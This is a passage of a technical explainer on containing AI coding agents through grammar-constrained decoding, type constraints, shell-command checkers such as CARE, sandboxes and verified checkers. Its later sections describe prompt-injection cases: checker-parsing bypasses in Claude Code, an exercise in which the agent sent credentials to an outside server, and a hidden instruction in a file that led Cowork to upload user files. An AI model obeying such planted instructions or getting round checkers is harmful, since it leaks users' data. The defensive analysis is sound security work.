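This text is not in the permitted language, but the database would run it and return every customer's totals. The runtime must therefore discard any output that does not end with the end token. OpenAI warns developers that a response may not match its schema if the model reaches the token limit or refuses for safety reasons.

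A grammar can also allow outputs that it should block. If the schema allows any order number, the model can still refund customer 18's order. A grammar can be too strict as well. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes agents that mark their tool calls with tags. If a developer applies a JSON grammar to the whole response, the mask blocks the tags, and the agent can no longer call its tools.

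*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) found that ordinary grammars for programming languages can weaken a model's refusals.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but it can badly distort the probabilities of whole strings. This happens because the parser checks only whether a token has at least one valid continuation, not how likely the model is to write one.

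Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. Weighted by probability, only 1% of the model's continuations after A are valid, while all of its continuations after B are. The mask allows both tokens because each has some valid continuation, so the software picks A 90% of the time.

Now suppose the model writes without a mask and the software discards every invalid string. The model produces a valid string starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with B with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Among the valid strings, the share that start with A is:

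```
0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.083
```

Among valid strings, the model therefore gives A a probability of about 8%, not 90%. With the mask, the software usually picks A and then forces generation into continuations to which the model assigns very low probability.

In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) show this happening in real code. They asked a model to complete a function that computes the rank of a matrix using PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which the current version of PyTorch no longer has, 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Masking raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%. The mask allowed `matrix_` because other valid names start that way, then blocked `rank`, which left `power` as the most likely choice.

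The grammar could also change an amount of money without anyone noticing. Suppose customer 17 asks for a refund of 400, but the shop's grammar limits refunds to 99. If the model writes one digit at a time, it writes `4` and then `0`, after which the grammar allows only the closing braces. The shop refunds 40, and nobody sees an error. A checker that read the finished call would have rejected 400, and the agent could then have passed the request to staff.

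### Grammar-aligned decoding and its successors

In 2024 Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims to produce valid strings with the same relative probabilities that the model gives them. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, define the target distribution as:

```
P*(w) = P(w) / (sum of P(v) over all strings v in the language)
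```

Here w is a valid string and P is the model's distribution without a mask. To sample from P* one token at a time, the software would weight each token by its chance of success:

```
q*(t | x) is proportional to p(t | x) × c(xt)
```

The factor c(xt) is the probability that the model, continuing freely after t, would produce a valid string. In the example, it is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Ordinary masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1, so it does not distort the probabilities at a step where all allowed tokens have the same chance of success.

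Computing c exactly requires considering every possible continuation. The simplest alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, but this can take a very long time. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the database SQLite, only 2 out of 500 outputs matched the required grammar.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from the samples it draws. It starts by treating every unexplored continuation as valid, then lowers its estimates as samples reach dead ends. The estimates eventually become correct, but this can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target distribution than 100 samples from ordinary masking.

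Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead improve an output that is already valid. Their method starts with a string w written under the mask, and uses the mask again to propose a replacement w′. In the simplest version, the model rewrites the whole string. If Q is the distribution that masking produces, the software accepts the replacement with probability:

```
min(1, [P(w′) / Q(w′)] / [P(w) / Q(w)])
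```

The ratio P(w) / Q(w) equals the product of the sums Z from every step in writing w. It is low when the mask removed a lot of probability. Suppose the 99% of continuations after A that are invalid all fail at the next step. The ratio is then 0.01 for strings that start with A and 1 for strings that start with B. The software always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts only 1% of proposed moves from B to A. After enough rounds, A's share settles at 8%.

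After ten rounds, this version was about five times closer to the target than ordinary masking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Other versions, which rewrite only the end of the string, were just over twice as close. One of these also produced better test files for SQLite. A program that tests software by running it on variations of such files reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3% when it started from files written under an ordinary mask. The improvement takes more computation because the model must write again in each round. The tests covered only one model.

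When much of the probability after a token falls on invalid continuations, AdapTrack may instead backtrack to that token and choose another. In the PyTorch example, it lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. On a set of real programs with similar problems, it completed function names correctly up to 39% more often than ordinary masking did. The gains on general programming tasks were at most 8%. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) treats masking, ASAp and several other methods as ways of searching a tree of partial programs, and lets developers search automatically for the best combination for a task. This improved the accuracy of small open models in Python, SQL and Rust.

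None of these methods helps if the language contains no good answer. When the customer asks for a refund of 400, even a perfect sampler has to output an amount of at most 99. The shop has to add a string to the language for these cases, such as a call that passes the request to staff.

### Types and other rules beyond context-free grammars

A context-free grammar cannot require a program to declare every variable before using it, or to store only numbers in a number variable. These rules matter more than syntax for generated code. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Niels Mündler and colleagues showing that about 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, are type errors and only about 6% are purely syntactic.

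In 2025, Mündler and colleagues built a type-constrained decoder for TypeScript. Each time the model proposes a token, the decoder checks whether the program so far could still become a well-typed program. If not, it rejects the token and tries another. The check has to account for how an expression might continue. If the program needs a number and the model writes `name`, a text variable, the decoder must not reject it yet, because `name.length` is a number. The implementation covers most of TypeScript but leaves out imports, type inference, types defined in the program, and calls to functions defined later in the program.

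Li and colleagues at Netflix went further by designing a simpler language, sLua, a restricted version of the scripting language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. They wanted a model to write new abilities and effects for a video game during play, when a script that crashed would stop the game.

sLua's grammar is split into small grammars with blanks. When the program needs a piece of text, for example, the software fills the blank with the variables and functions that can supply text at that point. When several small grammars could apply to what comes next, the software runs a parser for each and drops the ones that don't match what the model writes next.

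Because sLua also limits loops and forbids recursion, Li and colleagues could prove that every finished script for their game runs without errors and stops. LangSec advises using the least expressive language that does the job, and sLua's limits apply that advice to programs. The proof does not guarantee that the model will finish writing a script. In 80 attempts with a 32-billion-parameter open model, the only failures were scripts still unfinished after 1,500 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself.

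Even with the grammar, the open model produced fewer sets of scripts in the top range for quality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, produced without constraints (33 compared with 38). Both models had a chance to correct errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the scripts and may have favoured its own. Constrained generation ran at 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 without constraints. Li and colleagues limited the slowdown by checking the model's preferred token first, which is usually valid, instead of computing the whole mask.

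Both systems build their particular rules into the decoder. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, published in October, let a developer write the rules as an attribute grammar. This is a context-free grammar that also calculates a value for each node of the parse tree. The following rules calculate the type of an expression:

```
E → total         type(E) = number
E → status        type(E) = text
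E → E1 + E2       type(E) = number, if E1 and E2 are both numbers
                  type(E) = invalid, otherwise
```

While the model is writing, part of the tree is missing. AGDecode puts a placeholder there, turns the rules into logical constraints, and uses an automatic solver to check whether anything could fill the gap. It would accept `total +` because another number could follow, but it would block the `+` after `status` because nothing could then make the expression valid.

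Attribute grammars can also describe what a program does with its values. Maghera and colleagues wrote rules for C that forbid dividing by zero, using uninitialised variables, and dereferencing pointers that may be null. Under these rules, a program may divide by `n` only after it has ensured that `n` is not zero.

Such questions can be too hard for the solver to answer in time. AGDecode can then block the token, which is safe but may reject good programs, or let the model continue and check the longer program later. Maghera and colleagues tested the second option with CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, on 77 programming problems. The solver had five seconds for each check, and between 22% and 25% of checks ran out of time, depending on the randomness setting. The solver typically took one or two milliseconds to find a token invalid, but between one and two seconds to confirm that a token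 was valid.

A later check covers the whole program so far, so if it succeeds, it also validates the tokens that the solver skipped. If it fails, any of the skipped tokens may be the cause, and AGDecode cannot yet go back to replace one. An agent using this mode would have to wait until the complete program passes a check before running it. Maghera and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete if the solver always returns an answer, but their rules do not model memory fully and so cannot rule out every memory error. They give examples of tokens that AGDecode blocked but do not report the share of problems that the model solved.

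### When the constraint is too narrow

Biagiola and colleagues tested whether Mündler and colleagues' type constraints help models write working programs. They used six open models to generate about 104,000 TypeScript programs, half of them with the constraints, and ran each program's tests. The constraints did not improve the results in any configuration and nearly always made them worse. On the HumanEval benchmark, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

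Fewer of that model's constrained programs compiled, 90.9% compared with 98.1%, because some ran out of time or tokens. In one case, the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, began a call to a function named `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined further down. The decoder does not support this, so it blocked the name after `is`. The model wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. The resulting code had correct types but did the wrong thing.

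Biagiola and colleagues explain such results by comparing three languages: the programs the model is likely to write, the programs the developer wants, and the programs the constraint allows. They call the overlap between the three "alignment". The type constraint overlapped poorly with the other two. The decoder's type checker rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model had written without the constraint.

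One remedy is to train the model to stay within the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-32B for programs that passed the decoder's type checker. Its HumanEval score with constrained decoding rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the same trained model scored 82.0% without constraints.

The other remedy is to widen the constraint. For this they used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, because a grammar can cover its whole syntax. The table shows how often each model's output matched the expected file exactly:

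| Model | No grammar | Full grammar | No space allowed before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The full grammar helped the smallest model a lot but did not help the newest one, because the newest model already made almost no syntax errors. With strong models, the main reason to mask is therefore to guarantee limits on what they can write, rather than to improve their output.

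Forbidding a single optional space caused most of the newest model's attempts to run out of time, although the space has no effect on what a TOML file means. Forbidding comments or an alternative way of writing nested names made almost no difference to any of the models. A developer therefore cannot tell how much harm a restriction will do from how important it looks in the grammar.

This is awkward for an agent's designer, who makes the permitted language narrow on purpose. The shop cannot add `DELETE` to its grammar just because the model often writes it. It can describe the permitted language in the prompt, as Li and colleagues did for sLua, so that the model is less likely to start something that the mask will block. It can also allow more variation in form. The shop's refund grammar, which rejects any extra space, suits a checker but is risky as a mask. If the mask allows optional spaces,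 the model can write in its usual style, and the shop can then canonicalise the finished call before checking it.

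## Checking shell commands and scripts

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that reads text commands and starts other programs to copy files, install software or run tests. Shell commands are much harder to check than SQL. A checker can match every name in a query to the database's schema, but a shell command can start any program on the computer, and its effect often depends on things that aren't in its text.

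### Why the parse tree does not fix the effect

Suppose the shop keeps its sales reports as CSV files, and a coding agent writes this command to delete the old ones:

```
rm $OLD/*.csv
```

`rm` deletes the files it is given, `$OLD` stands for the value of a variable, and `*` matches any name. The command always has the same parse tree:

```
command
├── word ── rm
└── word
    ├── variable ── OLD
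    └── text ── /*.csv
```

But `rm` never receives the second word as written, because the shell rewrites it first. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, describe the four stages of this rewriting, called word expansion, in the standard that most Unix shells roughly follow:

1. The shell replaces variables with their values, `~` with a home folder, arithmetic with its result, and any command inside `$( )` with that command's output.
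2. It splits the results into separate arguments, normally wherever they contain spaces.
3. It replaces patterns such as `*.csv` with the names of matching files.
4. It removes quotation marks.

The value of `OLD` therefore determines what the command deletes:

| Value of `OLD` | What `rm` tries to delete |
|---|---|
| `reports/2024` | every CSV file in `reports/2024` |
| `old reports` | a file called `old`, and every CSV file in `reports` |
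| not set | every CSV file in the computer's top-level folder |

Greenberg and Blatt mention a script from the games platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because of a misunderstanding about shell expansion. A checker can't always expand a command in advance to see what it would do, because a command inside `$( )` has to run before anyone knows its output.

What a command does also depends on files. *Parsing [S]hell* (Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2018) describes a clean-up script in Debian, a version of Linux, that deleted everything of size 0 in a mail folder. The script's author had probably assumed that folders never have size 0. On one user's file system they could, so `rm` tried to delete a folder and failed, and the user couldn't uninstall the package. Other commands take almost all their instructions from a file. For example, `make clean` runs whatever clean-up steps the project's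 developers have written there.

Even a shell script's parse tree can depend on what happens when the script runs. A script can define an alias, which is a new name for a piece of text. Régis-Gianas and Treinen give an example of a script that runs another program and, depending on the result, makes a word an alias for either `for`, which begins a loop, or nothing. A later line that starts with this word is valid in one case and a syntax error in the other. Since the other program could be anything, no algorithm can parse every such script without running it. The grammar in the shell standard is also ambiguous, according to the paper on their parser, *Morbig*.

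These parsing problems are rare in practice. Morbig, which supports aliases only in simple positions, parsed all 31,521 standard shell scripts that Debian's packages ran during installation and removal. A checker can therefore get a tree for most ordinary scripts, but the tree may not show what a script will do.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a checker that could read every variable, file and program could not answer every question about what a script does. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem applies to any language in which people can write arbitrary programs, including the shell.

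Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, give a short proof for one such property, and the same argument works for deleting a file. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script deletes `orders.csv`. Take any program P that only calculates and doesn't touch any files, and put it in this script:

```
run P
rm orders.csv
```

The script deletes the file if P eventually stops, but never reaches the second line if P runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program P stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

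Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that no analyser can decide whether a program may fail on some input, even when the analyser is given only programs that always stop.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers, and never makes a mistake in either direction, but a sound checker is still possible if it sometimes refuses harmless programs. Møller and Schwartzbach call this kind of analysis conservative, because its result is either "yes, definitely" or "maybe". An agent's runtime can treat "maybe" as a refusal. A checker that refuses everything is sound but useless, so the engineering problem is to recognise as many harmless programs as possible.

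Rice noted that special methods would still exist for particular functions. We can see what `rm orders.csv` is meant to do without solving the halting problem. Designers can also restrict the language so that every program in it is easier to analyse, as Li and colleagues did with sLua. For the short commands that agents often write, missing information about variables and files is usually a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem.

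### Forbidden commands, allowed commands and structure

The simplest kind of checker searches each command for forbidden names or phrases. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 22 text patterns for destructive commands and commands that steal data. The list caught only 17.27% of the dangerous commands in the main test, though it blocked none of the safe ones. But on a set of published exploits, it did better overall than the paper's own, much more elaborate checker, because those exploits tended to use stock phrases. Such lists can catch familiar attacks with little effort, but, like AWS's list of forbidden SQL, they miss others.

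A list of allowed commands has the opposite default, because the checker refuses any program that isn't on it. But program names alone are not enough. `grep` only searches text, yet this command overwrites a file:

```
grep late orders.csv > summary.csv
```

The `>` makes the shell write the output of `grep` to `summary.csv`, replacing whatever was there. Some programs can also do more than their names suggest. For example, `find` can also delete the files it finds or run another program on each one. GTFOBins, a community catalogue, lists many ordinary programs that people can use to get around security restrictions.

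An allowed list therefore needs structural analysis, in which a parser identifies every program in the command, its options, and any files that the shell itself will write. A cautious designer can also refuse all forms of expansion. This grammar lets an agent list two folders and count the lines in their CSV files:

```
COMMAND → ls FOLDER | wc -l FOLDER/NAME.csv
FOLDER  → reports | invoices
NAME    → LETTER | LETTER NAME
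LETTER  → a | b | c | ... | z
```

No string in this language contains a variable, a pattern or a quotation mark, so the text determines exactly which arguments the program receives. The runtime can start the program directly, without a shell, much as a prepared statement keeps values away from the SQL parser. The command's effect still depends on whether `ls` is the usual program and whether `march.csv` is a link to another file. The language is also far too small for an agent that writes and tests software.

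A checker that permits a larger language needs a more complicated parser, and a mistake in that parser can defeat the whole check. Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command, but runs some automatically if its checker classifies them as safe. According to MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-66032, errors in how the checker parsed shell commands allowed attackers to bypass its read-only check and run arbitrary code. To do this reliably, they had to get untrusted text into the model's context. The record classifies the flaw as command injection and rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.93, which, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), most users received through automatic updates.

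GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) describes another parsing error in the same read-only check, which allowed writes to arbitrary files on the user's computer. Anthropic fixed this one too. Both errors caused false accepts in a checker that was supposed to allow only harmless commands, so a cautious policy is not enough if the parser misreads the command.

### How CARE scores a command

Liu and colleagues' checker, also called CARE, combines structural analysis with lists of known programs, files and attacks. It checks each command separately before the shell runs it. It is given the location of the agent's workspace and can look up where file pointers lead, but it has no access to the user's request or the earlier conversation.

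CARE first normalises the command without running anything. It unwraps commands nested inside a call to another shell, simplifies quotation marks, and undoes some common ways of disguising text. It keeps the original text for later comparison.

Next, a parser builds the command's tree. If parsing fails and the text contains signs of danger, CARE blocks the command. Otherwise it calculates four scores between 0 and 1:

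| Evidence | Example of a low score | Example of a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.05 for passing output to an ordinary program | 1.00 for passing text to a shell to run | 0.1 |
| Meaning | 0.00 for a program that only reads | 1.00 for erasing a disk | 0.3 |
| Paths | 0.00 for the agent's workspace | 1.00 for the system's password file | 0.3 |
| Known patterns | 0.00 if nothing matches | up to 1.00 for a documented attack | 0.3 |

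The score for meaning comes from a list of about 250 programs, with adjustments for risky options. Reading an ordinary system file gives a path score of 0.10, and changing it gives 0.70. Files that contain secrets score at least 0.85 either way. The patterns come from 139 rules, most of them based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

CARE multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. It allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one with a total of 0.35 or more. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer copying a finished program to another computer:

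```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

This is a network transfer, so it scores 0.40 for meaning. It also matches a rule about copying files between computers, which scores 0.75. The structure and path scores are both 0, giving a total of:

```
0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345
```

The command falls just inside the uncertain range. CARE blocks some uncertain commands, such as those that access secret files, without further review and sends the rest to a language model with a summary of the evidence. In this case the model allowed the transfer. In the main test, 117 of 549 commands were uncertain. CARE blocked 94 of them and sent the other 23 to the model, which allowed three.

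A program that isn't on CARE's list scores 0.35 for meaning. Meaning has a weight of 0.3, so this adds only 0.105 to the total, and CARE allows the program unless something else counts against it. This avoids blocking every unfamiliar development tool, but it makes CARE work more like a list of forbidden programs than a list of allowed ones.

Most of CARE's ability to recognise danger comes from what its developers knew about particular programs and files, and the parser contributes little. Removing the structural layer from the static version, which doesn't use a language model, lowered its F1 (a combined measure of accuracy) by only 1.79 percentage points, compared with 26.68 for removing the list of program meanings and 16.95 for removing the path scores. Liu and colleagues say that parsing is still important for separating the parts of complicated commands.

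### What CARE's results imply

The main test contained 220 dangerous commands, mostly from two public collections of attacks, and 329 safe ones. The table compares CARE with its static version, which blocks every uncertain command:

| Measure | No guard | Static CARE | Full CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked (recall) | 0% | 75.91% | 75.91% |
| Safe commands blocked (false-positive rate) | 0% | 1.82% | 0.91% |
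| F1 | 0% | 84.99% | 85.64% |
| Average time per command | 0 ms | 0.34 ms | 2.32 ms |
| Realised harm in a separate sandbox test | 74.83% | 37.33% | 52.50% |

Full CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous commands and three of the safe ones, and missed 53 dangerous ones. F1 combines these counts:

```
F1 = 2 × 167 / (2 × 167 + 3 + 53) = 334 / 390 ≈ 85.64%
```

An F1 of 86% sounds reassuring, but it depends on how common dangerous commands are. They made up 40% of this test, and would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 commands is harmful. Out of 100,000 commands, 100 are then harmful and 99,900 are harmless:

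```
harmful commands blocked:      100 × 0.7591 ≈  76
harmful commands allowed:      100 −     76 =  24
harmless commands blocked:  99,900 × 0.0091 ≈ 909
```

Only about one in 13 blocked commands would be harmful, and F1 would fall to about 14%, even though the checker would work as well as before. Users who had to review every blocked command would mostly see false alarms, and they might start approving commands without reading them.

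The number of false alarms also varies with the kind of work. In a test of everyday tasks, full CARE blocked only one of 300 commands, and agents completed as many tasks with it as without it when they had five turns per task. On three outside test sets, it blocked 8% to 13% of safe commands. Those sets deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous, such as ones that delete temporary files, but a coding agent may well need to run such commands.

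For the sandbox test, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 commands from prompts describing attacks. They ran the commands in an isolated environment and counted how many both passed the checker and executed successfully. Without a guard, 74.83% did. The static version cut this to 37.33%, but full CARE only cut it to 52.50%, because its language model, which had halved false alarms in the main test, allowed many uncertain commands that the static version blocked. Liu and colleagues think this may be because the same model wrote the attacks and judged them.

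CARE is therefore a useful filter, but it doesn't contain an agent. Liu and colleagues describe it as "partial risk reduction rather than complete containment". The shop could state a limit on what its four permitted queries might do, but nobody can do that for the commands CARE accepts. An attacker can also keep trying. If five differently worded attacks each had an independent 24% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but an attacker who learned from each refusal could do better. An attacker could also spread the harm over several commands that look harmless separately, which CARE was not designed to detect.

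### Limiting effects with a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, whatever its text looks like. Programs open files, connect to the network and start other programs by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls. By the time `rm` makes the system call to delete a file, the shell has already expanded the command, so the call names the actual file. The operating system can allow or refuse the call without predicting what the program will do next, so Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle.

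Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox of this kind for Claude Code. Commands can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. The limits also apply to any scripts or programs a command starts. Anthropic considers both limits necessary. Without the network limit, an agent that obeyed a planted instruction could send secret files to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox.

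Unlike CARE, this can ensure that no command changes a file outside the project folder, provided the operating system enforces the rule correctly and nobody grants an exception. A sandbox limited to the test area could have prevented the accidental deletion of 48,218 files through folder pointers, as long as it checked the files' actual locations.

The sandbox also reduces the need for human approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The sandbox reduced these requests by 84%. Anthropic also tried automating approvals with auto mode, which catches about 83% of cases where the agent does more than it should. The 17% it misses are a good reason to limit what the agent can reach as well.

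In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that compared the agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have worked. A command checker might recognise the name of a credentials file, but it would have to do so however the command was written.

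Sandboxes can fail too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a list of approved network destinations that included Anthropic's own service. A hidden instruction in a file could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox correctly allowed the connection, but the sandbox's designers had not considered all the functions the service offered. Anthropic fixed this by blocking requests that didn't carry the session's own credentials.

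In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can let a command run unsandboxed. Willison (2026) points out that few sandbox products have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

### What a command check adds

A sandbox can't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones where it allows changes. An agent that can edit the project folder can also delete a week's work there that hasn't been backed up. A command check can ask the user before a large deletion, or require a backup first. CARE is not well suited to this job, because its path score treats every write to the workspace as harmless. A checker used with a sandbox should concentrate on the actions the sandbox permits.

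Checking a script before it runs can also prevent half-finished work. If the sandbox blocks the fifth step, the first four have already run. A checker that detects the forbidden step in advance can reject the whole script.

The sandbox in turn makes the checker's mistakes less serious. If a flaw like CVE-2025-66032 lets an attacker run arbitrary code, that code can reach only the files and servers the sandbox allows, unless the command has an exception.

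Some actions are easier to check by looking at the request a program sends than at the shell command that started it. In the online version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all communication with Git, which stores versions of a program's code. The agent can write its Git command in any form, but the proxy checks that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch, and adds the real credentials only after this check. The proxy doesn't have to understand the shell's expansion rules, because the shell has already expanded the command before the request reaches the proxy.

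Developers can also avoid giving an agent a shell when it doesn't need one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tools required for its current step and sandboxing any code it runs. An agent adding up costs should have a calculator but no way to send email. If the shop's agent only needs to count the lines in a sales report, a tool that takes the report's name and returns the count is enough.

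## Proving properties of generated programs before they run

A checker can predict little about what most shell commands will do, because the shell was not designed to make them predictable. Other languages have rules which guarantee that any program following them will have a particular property every time it runs, so a checker can bound the program's behaviour by reading its text. sLua, the language for game scripts, works this way, and engineers applied the same idea to machine code long before agents existed.

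### Native Client's rules for machine code

Google's Native Client let websites run machine code, the bytes that a processor executes directly, inside a browser. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) explain in *Native Client* that JavaScript was too slow for work such as physics simulations. The browser ran code from any website without asking the user, so a checker had to reject dangerous programs before they ran.

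An accepted program could read and write only its own data region and run only the code in its own code region. It could not use certain instructions, such as those that call the operating system, and it could reach the browser only through fixed entry points. The x86 processors in most personal computers helped enforce the memory limits by confining the program to regions recorded in special registers, so the checker had to ensure that no instruction changed or bypassed those registers.

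A checker that parses an x86 program to look for forbidden instructions can miss some, because x86 instructions vary in length and nothing in the bytes marks where one begins. If the program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the bytes from there as different instructions, which the checker never examined.

Native Client prevented this with rules about alignment, which Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *RockSalt*, list as follows:

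1. Starting from the first byte, the code parses into permitted instructions that leave the special registers alone.
2. Every 32nd byte begins an instruction.
3. Any jump to a calculated address comes immediately after an instruction that rounds the address down to a multiple of 32.
4. The rounding instruction and its jump are in the same 32-byte block.
5. Any jump to a fixed address lands on the start of an instruction, and never between a rounding instruction and its jump.

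Suppose a program calculates the address 1,003. The rounding instruction changes it to 992, which is 31 × 32. The second rule ensures that an instruction begins there, and the checker has already approved that instruction. The last two rules stop a program from skipping the rounding.

Ordinary compilers don't produce code like this, so Google modified one to add the rounding instructions and some padding. Nobody has to trust the modified compiler, because the checker examines its output. The checker had fewer than 600 statements of C.

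### How RockSalt proves its checker correct

Google held a contest that exposed exploitable bugs in early versions of the checker, even though it is a short program. Morrisett and colleagues replaced it with RockSalt, which uses three regular expressions. One matches instructions that continue to the next instruction, one matches jumps to fixed addresses, and one matches a rounding instruction together with its jump.

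RockSalt works through the program from the first byte and rejects it if at any point none of the three patterns matches. It records where each match starts and where each fixed jump leads. At the end, it checks that a match starts at the target of every fixed jump and at every 32nd byte. A rounding instruction and its jump count as one match, so no jump can land between them. RockSalt converts the patterns to finite automata, the largest of which has only 61 states.

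Morrisett and colleagues wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant. They first modeled the processor, with a grammar for its instructions and a definition of what each one does. In this model, a state is safe if the special registers and the program's code are unchanged and the next instruction is at a recorded starting address. They proved that a program in a safe state always reaches another safe state after one instruction, or after two if the first rounds an address. A program that starts in a safe state therefore stays within its regions however long it runs and whatever input it receives.

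This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because RockSalt rejects many harmless programs, including most of what an unmodified compiler would produce. The proof involves reasoning about only one or two instructions at a time, so nobody has to predict what the program will compute.

Morrisett and colleagues tried to prove that no string of bytes could represent two different instructions. They failed because they had copied one bit wrongly from Intel's manual, a mistake that testing had missed. The mistake affected a common instruction, but in a form that compilers seldom produce.

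The guarantee still depends on things outside the proof. The processor model could be wrong, although it agreed with a real processor on more than 10 million instructions. The proof also doesn't cover the translation of the verified checker into C, which Morrisett and colleagues did by hand in fewer than 100 lines. The model leaves out floating-point arithmetic, interrupts and programs that run on several processors at once. The definitions took about 5,000 lines and the proofs another 10,000. On a program compiled from 200,000 lines of C, the checker took 0.24 seconds, while Google's took 0.90 seconds.

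The theorem doesn't cover what a program does within its own regions. A photo editor could pass the check and still ruin the photo. It could also send any data through the permitted interface, and Yee and colleagues leave the recipient to validate that data.

### Programs that come with proofs

RockSalt can check a program without help because the rules are rigid. A more flexible approach is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program includes a proof that it obeys the policy. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a false proof will fail the check.

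Researchers have recently applied this idea to eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor the computer. Before Linux runs one of these programs, its verifier checks that the program stays within its memory and always stops. The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the range of values each variable could have.

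These ranges can be too crude. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space:

```
used = write at most 800 bytes, starting at 0
write at most (800 - used) bytes, starting at used
```

The second write can never go past byte 800, because `used + (800 - used)` is always 800. But the verifier tracks the starting point and the length separately, each as a value from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

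A framework called BCF lets the user's side of the system settle such cases. The kernel writes down the condition under which the program would be unsafe:

```
0 ≤ used ≤ 800   and   used + (800 - used) > 800
```

An ordinary program outside the kernel then looks for a proof that this can never be true. Here the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. If the kernel's proof checker accepts it, the verifier can continue. Proofs like this have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it would otherwise have rejected.

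However, the system's security now depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. It accepted the conclusions of some kinds of steps without checking them, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. They proved in Lean that their replacement, Keel, accepts a proof only if the unsafe condition is impossible. They also proved that Keel makes no memory errors and runs in time proportional to the size of its input. It is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Keel still relies on the verifier to write the right condition, because otherwise a valid proof doesn't show that the program is safe.

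### eBPF's record of bugs

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 520 were in the verifier, 222 were in the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine code, and 1,851 were in the runtime, which includes the functions and data structures that accepted programs use. Most of the cases came from kernel bug fixes rather than published security reports, so the total probably includes many bugs that nobody could have exploited.

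One flaw in the verifier resembled AWS's incomplete list of forbidden SQL. The verifier's list of pointer types on which programs could not do arithmetic omitted a type that Linux had recently added. Attackers could use the omission to read and write kernel memory.

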